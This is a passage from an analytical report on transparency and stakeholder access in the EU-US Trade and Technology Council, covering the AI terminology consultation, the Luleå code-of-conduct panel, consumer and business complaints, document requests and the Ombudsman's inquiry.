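The Commission had warned people not to include personal information, and the experts published the comments without the contributors' names. This protected individuals but made it harder for readers to see whether the suggestions came mainly from companies, researchers or civil society, or whose suggestions the experts had adopted. On the US dockets, by contrast, readers could usually see which organisation had sent a comment. The second edition links to the comments on a file-sharing site belonging to the think tank CEPS, so access depends on CEPS keeping the file online.

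The second edition names the six experts who made the decisions, which met part of the consumer groups' request for transparency. Three worked for NIST and one for the Commission. The others were Gry Hasselbalch of InTouchAI.eu, an EU-funded project on international cooperation on AI, and Andrea Renda of CEPS. No company, consumer organisation or union had a place in the group. It therefore did not favour industry, nor did it give industry, civil society and academia equal places.

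Renda also directed the Trade and Technology Dialogue. He knew what stakeholders had said at its events, which must have helped him understand the comments. But his dual role also gave the organiser of those events a say in which comments to accept. Contributors who thought the experts had treated a proposal unfairly could not ask anyone independent for a second opinion.

Some of the experts' own publications also served as sources. The definition of "human-centric AI" draws on work by Hasselbalch, and the one for "adversarial machine learning" on a report co-written by Elham Tabassi of NIST. This was another reason to have someone from outside the group check the decisions, though such overlap is not surprising in a small field and officials presumably chose the experts for their knowledge.

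### The Luleå panel and the AI code of conduct

The TTC's other main text on AI in 2023 was a voluntary code of conduct for companies. Vestager announced it on 31 May, during a panel on large AI models at the Luleå meeting. She and Raimondo took part with six outside speakers, and Renda moderated.

Three of the six speakers led AI companies: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Brad Smith of Microsoft and Jonas Andrulis of the German developer Aleph Alpha. The others were Daniel Gillblad of AI Sweden, the national centre for applied AI; Gemma Galdon-Clavell of Eticas, a consultancy that audits algorithms; and Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American digital rights group. No speaker came from a consumer organisation or a trade union.

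According to Ford, Amodei said that AI was progressing quickly but people were still poor at measuring it. He asked the EU and US to fund the development of standards and evaluations by industry, civil society and academia, and eventually to adopt a common set. Smith supported joint action by the EU, the G7 countries, India and Indonesia. He wanted governments to keep learning about the technology and to build on existing international cooperation on standards.

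Givens was more concerned with the effects AI was already having on people's rights and opportunities. She called for rigorous audits that the industry could not capture, and for more work on the roadmap's plan to track risks and incidents. She also wanted the TTC to involve civil society more deeply, because people comfortable with technical subjects tended to dominate discussions of AI governance. Her call for audits was similar to BEUC and TACD's demand for independent assessment, so the ministers heard the consumer groups' concern even though no consumer group was on the panel.

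Vestager described the code as voluntary standards that companies could adopt before any country had passed legislation. She said the EU and US would soon present a draft to other countries, and Raimondo expected the TTC's work to become part of the G7's. This timetable left little room for consultation. The speakers could comment on the idea of a code, but Ford's summary does not mention a draft for them to discuss or an invitation for public comment. It is unclear whether officials consulted anyone outside government on the wording before the work passed to the G7.

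## Complaints about secrecy and unequal access, and the replies

Consumer groups began complaining about secrecy before the TTC first met. On 28 September 2021, the day before the Pittsburgh meeting, the Transatlantic Consumer Dialogue (TACD) issued a press release, *Lack of transparency could thwart the strong consumer safeguards* (2021). TACD welcomed the EU's decision to update the public in mid-September but condemned the US for a "closed-doors policy". Lori Wallach of the consumer group Public Citizen said the US government had not consulted any consumer or other non-business interests.

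Some groups feared that the TTC would benefit companies. Claire Fernandez of European Digital Rights, a network of digital rights organisations, warned against letting business groups use it to influence the EU's AI and platform rules "through the backdoor". Her warning came before the first meeting, so she could hardly have had an example. But the EU institutions were still negotiating the AI Act, so officials could have made transatlantic commitments that put pressure on the legislators.

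Monique Goyens, BEUC's director general, asked the EU and the US for a website with meeting reports and for regular briefings. BEUC (2021) noted that the Commission already published meeting reports and held debriefings on its trade negotiations. Consumer groups did have some access at the time of the Pittsburgh meeting, since Goyens was due to speak at an online roundtable for stakeholders that day.

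The Commission opened Futurium three weeks later, which gave the working groups a website. Reports of the groups' own meetings were harder to find, and at least two people later asked officials where the minutes were.

### Short notice in the US

The Transatlantic Consumer Dialogue (TACD) returned to the subject before the College Park meeting of December 2022. In TACD's *Trade and Technology Council* (2022), the group's US co-chair, Edmund Mierzwinski of the consumer group U.S. PIRG, described outreach to American civil society as "ad hoc and short notice at best". He said officials gave groups no more than 18 hours to prepare when inviting their views for ministerial meetings. American groups often learned the time and place of a meeting from contacts in Brussels.

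Mierzwinski did not give the dates of these invitations, so the figure is hard to check. People must have had more notice of the question session with the commissioners that November, since there was time for a poll. But that was a European event, and he was mainly complaining about the American side. Eighteen hours' notice would be very little for a network like TACD, whose members would have to agree on a position before sending it.

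Mierzwinski also said that officials had set no comment periods for agendas, proposals or outcomes in general. The US Commerce Department had by then asked for comments on export controls and supply chains, but neither request covered a ministerial agenda or the AI roadmap, which was about to come out.

The US government is not known to have answered the complaint about the 18 hours. It did include Public Citizen among the twelve organisations at the U.S. Department of Commerce roundtable, so it did not consult only businesses during the TTC's life. The US trade office's 2024 request for comments gave people much more time, but it came after the last ministerial meeting.

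### The commissioners' answer on Futurium

The Commission answered its critics in public. At the November 2022 session, Léa Auffret of BEUC told Vestager and Dombrovskis that civil society was frustrated by the lack of a real exchange. She said that groups could post on Futurium but did not know whether this was useful, and that the content of the TTC's discussions was unclear. She asked for the commissioners' long-term plan to improve engagement and transparency.

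According to the Trade and Technology Dialogue, Vestager replied that contributions on Futurium had been essential to the working groups and that she was open to discussing improvements. Dombrovskis said officials always took Futurium input into account. He also announced a series of stakeholder events for the first half of 2023.

Those events took place, so the answer led to more opportunities to speak. But Auffret had asked what became of written contributions, and according to the Dialogue's summary, neither commissioner mentioned a paper that had changed anything. Dombrovskis's assurance may have been true, since officials can take a paper into account and still reject it. But BEUC could not tell from it whether officials had understood its arguments or why they disagreed. Each working group could have answered the question better by publishing a short note of the main proposals and its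 response to them than by holding another event.

The long-term plan was also missing. The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC 2022) similarly regretted that the Commission had not renewed its expert group on trade agreements or created a comparable permanent structure for consultation. The committee wanted its own place at ministerial meetings, so it was not neutral, but its regret shows that campaigners were not the only ones dissatisfied.

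### Business made similar complaints

Business associations had many of the same problems. In *The future of the Trade and Technology Council* (2024), AmCham EU complained that deadlines were too short, that it was unclear how officials used feedback, and that stakeholders had no proper transatlantic platform. It wanted more targeted and realistic requests for input, and an explanation of the conclusions officials had drawn from the replies. It argued that these changes would encourage business leaders to take part.

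It also asked the two sides to name the agencies, departments and officials involved in each working group. A few months earlier, AmCham EU's *EU-US Trade and Technology Council Fifth Ministerial* (2023) had said that stakeholders needed to know more about the scope of the groups' work before they could offer constructive input. The paper also called for more formal engagement on the AI code of conduct Vestager had announced that May.

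Other business groups made similar requests. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S.-EU Trade & Technology Council* (2024), the Chamber and BusinessEurope asked officials to engage more regularly and transparently and to explain more clearly how they weighed contributions. DIGITALEUROPE wanted regular meetings, announced well in advance. The National Foreign Trade Council (2024) supported the TTC but thought it needed to significantly improve how it sought feedback.

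AmCham EU, DIGITALEUROPE, and the Chamber jointly with BusinessEurope all recommended the January 2024 sustainable trade workshop as a model. DIGITALEUROPE had hosted a roundtable there, so it was partly praising its own work. The workshop did benefit from a defined subject and a report with participants' suggestions. It is unclear whether consumer groups thought as highly of it.

The Leuven meeting three months later was a step backwards because stakeholders could only watch a public conversation. In her article for CEPA, Micol Bertolini also complained that senior executives had not taken part, that parliamentarians had been "kept distant", and that the leaders had avoided discussing reforms such as fewer working groups or a formal secretariat. A secretariat could have kept a common calendar and reminded officials to answer contributions. Bertolini gave her own opinion, but she worked for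 AmCham EU, so her article should not count as independent think-tank support for the business view.

### What each side wanted from the talks

Consumer and business groups therefore wanted many of the same changes to the process: more notice, clearer information about what officials were discussing, and some account of what happened to their input. Officials could have made these inexpensive changes without choosing between the groups' views on regulation.

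The groups wanted different things on regulation. Goyens said in 2021 that the talks should "in no way" give the US influence over how the EU regulated important consumer topics. Mierzwinski argued that digital rules protecting individual rights and the public interest were not trade barriers. The Transatlantic Consumer Dialogue supported voluntary exchanges between regulators if these were transparent, involved all stakeholders and could lead to benefits such as safer products or better privacy. BEUC suggested joint action to remove unsafe products from the transatlantic market.

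Business groups hoped the TTC would reduce the differences between the two sides' rules, or at least the cost of those differences. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2021) wanted all the working groups to have regular dialogues with stakeholders and legislators, partly to "avoid new regulatory barriers". AmCham EU recommended aligning the definition of AI systems with those of international organisations. DIGITALEUROPE favoured interoperable AI regulation, built on common standards and terminology, but said it should respect each side's legal framework. NFTC wanted the TTC to deal more effectively with what it called the EU's digital sovereignty measures.

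AmCham EU could see a shared AI definition as a success, while BEUC feared that it would influence EU legislation. More consultation would have made this disagreement clearer to officials but would not have resolved it.

The difference also affected the kind of openness each side needed. A company that wants lower trade costs can get much of what it needs from regular private meetings with officials. Consumer groups needed published agendas and records to check whether such meetings were weakening EU rules. If officials had responded to all these complaints by holding more private meetings, they might have satisfied business but left consumer groups worse off.

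### Requests for documents

People who could not find records on Futurium could request them from the Commission under Regulation 1049/2001. The Commission has 15 working days to reply and can extend this by another 15. If it refuses, the applicant can ask it to review the decision, and can then complain to the European Ombudsman or go to court.

Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that investigates corporate lobbying, asked the Commission's trade department for documents three times. *Trade and Technology Council* (da Silva, 2021), sent the day after the Pittsburgh meeting, requested the agenda, minutes, proposals, list of participants and stakeholders' papers. *Meetings EU-US TTC* (Vranken, 2022) requested records of the department's contacts with industry since the start of that year, and *TTC meetings* (Vranken, 2024) requested the same records for early 2024.

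In *Communication on the EU-US Trade & Technology Council*, the journalist Wetzels (2023) asked the Commission's competition department for its correspondence and meeting records about the TTC. In *Documents about the EU-US Trade and Technology Council*, Charles M asked the Commission's digital department for agendas, briefings, minutes and emails from three ministerial meetings, and for the names of the units involved in the working groups.

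| Request | Deadline after extensions | First result |
|---|---|---|
| da Silva, 30 September 2021 | 15 November 2021 | Redacted agenda and report, after 9 December |
| Vranken, 3 November 2022 | 15 December 2022 | 31 numbered files, in or after February 2023 |
| Wetzels, 12 May 2023 | 19 July 2023 | Refusal of all 78 documents, 10 July |
| Charles M, 17 August 2023 | 28 September 2023 | List of working group contact points, after the deadline |
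| Vranken, 26 March 2024 | 15 May 2024 | 12 of 14 numbered files, after the deadline |

The Commission missed the extended deadline in four of the five cases. Late replies were common across the institution, so these delays do not show that it was hiding the TTC in particular. The European Parliament unanimously backed an Ombudsman report on the problem in March 2024, according to The Brussels Times' *EU transparency complaints spike as Ombudsman warns of document delays*. But the delays made the documents less useful. Vranken sent his first request a month before the College Park meeting and received the files more than two months after it, too late for anyone to use them to influence what ministers agreed there.

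Charles M's experience illustrates how hard it was to find even basic information. The department proposed limiting his request to 15 documents at most, and he narrowed it. Besides its letter and an inventory, the department sent him only a list of EU contact points for the working groups, for which he thanked it. Such a list would have been useful to anyone posting on Futurium, and AmCham EU requested something similar the following March.

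### The industry meetings

The files released to Vranken are the best evidence about private business access to the TTC. About half of the 31 files from 2022 appear from their names to be minutes or reports of meetings and calls. The rest include letters, position papers and presentations. BusinessEurope's name appears on more files than any other organisation's. Other files concern AmCham EU, the technology association ITI, the chambers of commerce federation Eurochambres and a roundtable of the Trans-Atlantic Business Council.

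The 2024 request covered less than three months. Vranken received files on meetings or calls with the German industry federation BDI, the German car and machinery associations, BusinessEurope, the retailer Walmart and the shipping company CMA CGM. The titles of some other files do not name the company. Two of the fourteen numbered documents are missing from the released set.

Industry had regular direct contact with the trade department about the TTC. The files do not show that it had better access than other groups, because Vranken asked only about industry. Consumer groups may have had similar meetings that fell outside his request. One of the 2022 files concerns a meeting with the "social partners", the EU's term for employers and unions.

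Proving unequal access would require counting all the department's TTC meetings over the same period and comparing the numbers for business, unions, consumer groups and academics. It would also help to know how senior the officials were and whether the meetings came before or after the important decisions. Lobbying figures for the AI Act are no substitute, since that law went through a different process with different decision-makers.

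Groups that had access were not always satisfied either. BusinessEurope had several recorded contacts with the department in 2022, but its representative asked the commissioners that November how business could be more involved.

### The competition department's 78 documents

Wetzels had the longest dispute. Vestager was also the competition commissioner, so his request to the competition department covered her correspondence about the TTC. The department found 78 documents and refused to release any. It argued that disclosure would reveal the Commission's approaches and preferences, weaken its negotiating position and damage trust with the US.

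This was a severe response, even though EU law lets institutions protect international relations. The trade department granted full or partial access to 75% of the documents it identified in 2023, according to the European Commission's *Transparency in EU trade policy*. But that figure covers all subjects, and some TTC papers may have been more sensitive than average.

On 24 July 2023, Wetzels asked for a review. He argued that the Commission had not explained how disclosure would cause actual harm and had not considered releasing parts of the documents. He also argued that trade negotiations usually end with a treaty or a breakdown, but the TTC had no end date, so the need to protect "ongoing" talks could keep its papers secret indefinitely.

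The Commission missed its September deadline for the review, and Wetzels complained to the Ombudsman on 2 November. Emily O'Reilly, then the Ombudsman, opened an inquiry three weeks later. The Commission told her staff in January 2024 that it had wrongly identified some of the documents. After a reminder, it gave them 50 documents to inspect.

The European Ombudsman's *Proposal for a solution in the above case* (2024) reports that eight of the 50 documents were already public, including position papers from DIGITALEUROPE and other business groups, and a climate paper posted on Futurium itself. The Commission had apparently released three more in response to someone else's request. Many of the rest concerned practical arrangements for meetings and events. The inspectors found nothing about the Commission's negotiating position and took the preliminary view that disclosure would not harm international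 relations.

O'Reilly also reminded the Commission of its promise of "a fully transparent and inclusive process" for the TTC. On 15 April 2024, she proposed that it reconsider the request and give the widest possible access. She asked for a reply by 16 July.

The Commission adopted a new decision on 23 June and sent Wetzels the accompanying documents on a USB stick. The Ombudsman closed the case on 25 October 2024 as "solution achieved", while Wetzels's request page lists the request as partially successful. It is unclear how many documents he received in full. The Ombudsman's intervention worked, but the new decision came more than thirteen months after the first request and after the TTC's last ministerial meeting.

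O'Reilly's office accepted some secrecy in at least one trade case. The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission’s refusal to give full public access*, which concerned the trade department's papers on the AI Act rather than the TTC, accepted that the Commission could withhold limited passages to protect its position in trade negotiations. In Wetzels's case, the Commission wrongly applied this argument to all the documents, apparently without checking each one for sensitive content.

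### The Ombudsman's wider proposals

O'Reilly also examined the TTC's transparency on her own initiative. She had begun by April 2024, when she referred to this work in her letter about Wetzels's case. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudsman makes proposals to improve transparency of EU-US Trade and Technology Council* is undated, but it must be later than May 2023 because it mentions the launch of a similar council with India that month.

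Her first proposal was that the Commission publish agendas before ministerial and working group meetings. Groups would then have known when a subject was coming up and could have sent their views while officials were still discussing it. She also wanted the Commission to give its departments guidance on what to publish, so that the information was consistent between working groups and did not depend on how organised each department was.

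O'Reilly's other proposals concerned participation. She asked the Commission to do more to obtain inclusive and diverse input, and to explain clearly how it considered that input in the TTC's work. Auffret had put a similar question to the commissioners, and business groups asked for much the same explanation. O'Reilly encouraged the Commission to adopt these measures for its other trade and technology councils.

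The Ombudsman's proposals were sensible but not binding, and it is unclear how the Commission replied to them. They also could not apply to US agencies, because the Ombudsman examines only EU institutions. Those agencies could have continued to give groups 18 hours' notice even if the Commission had accepted every proposal.
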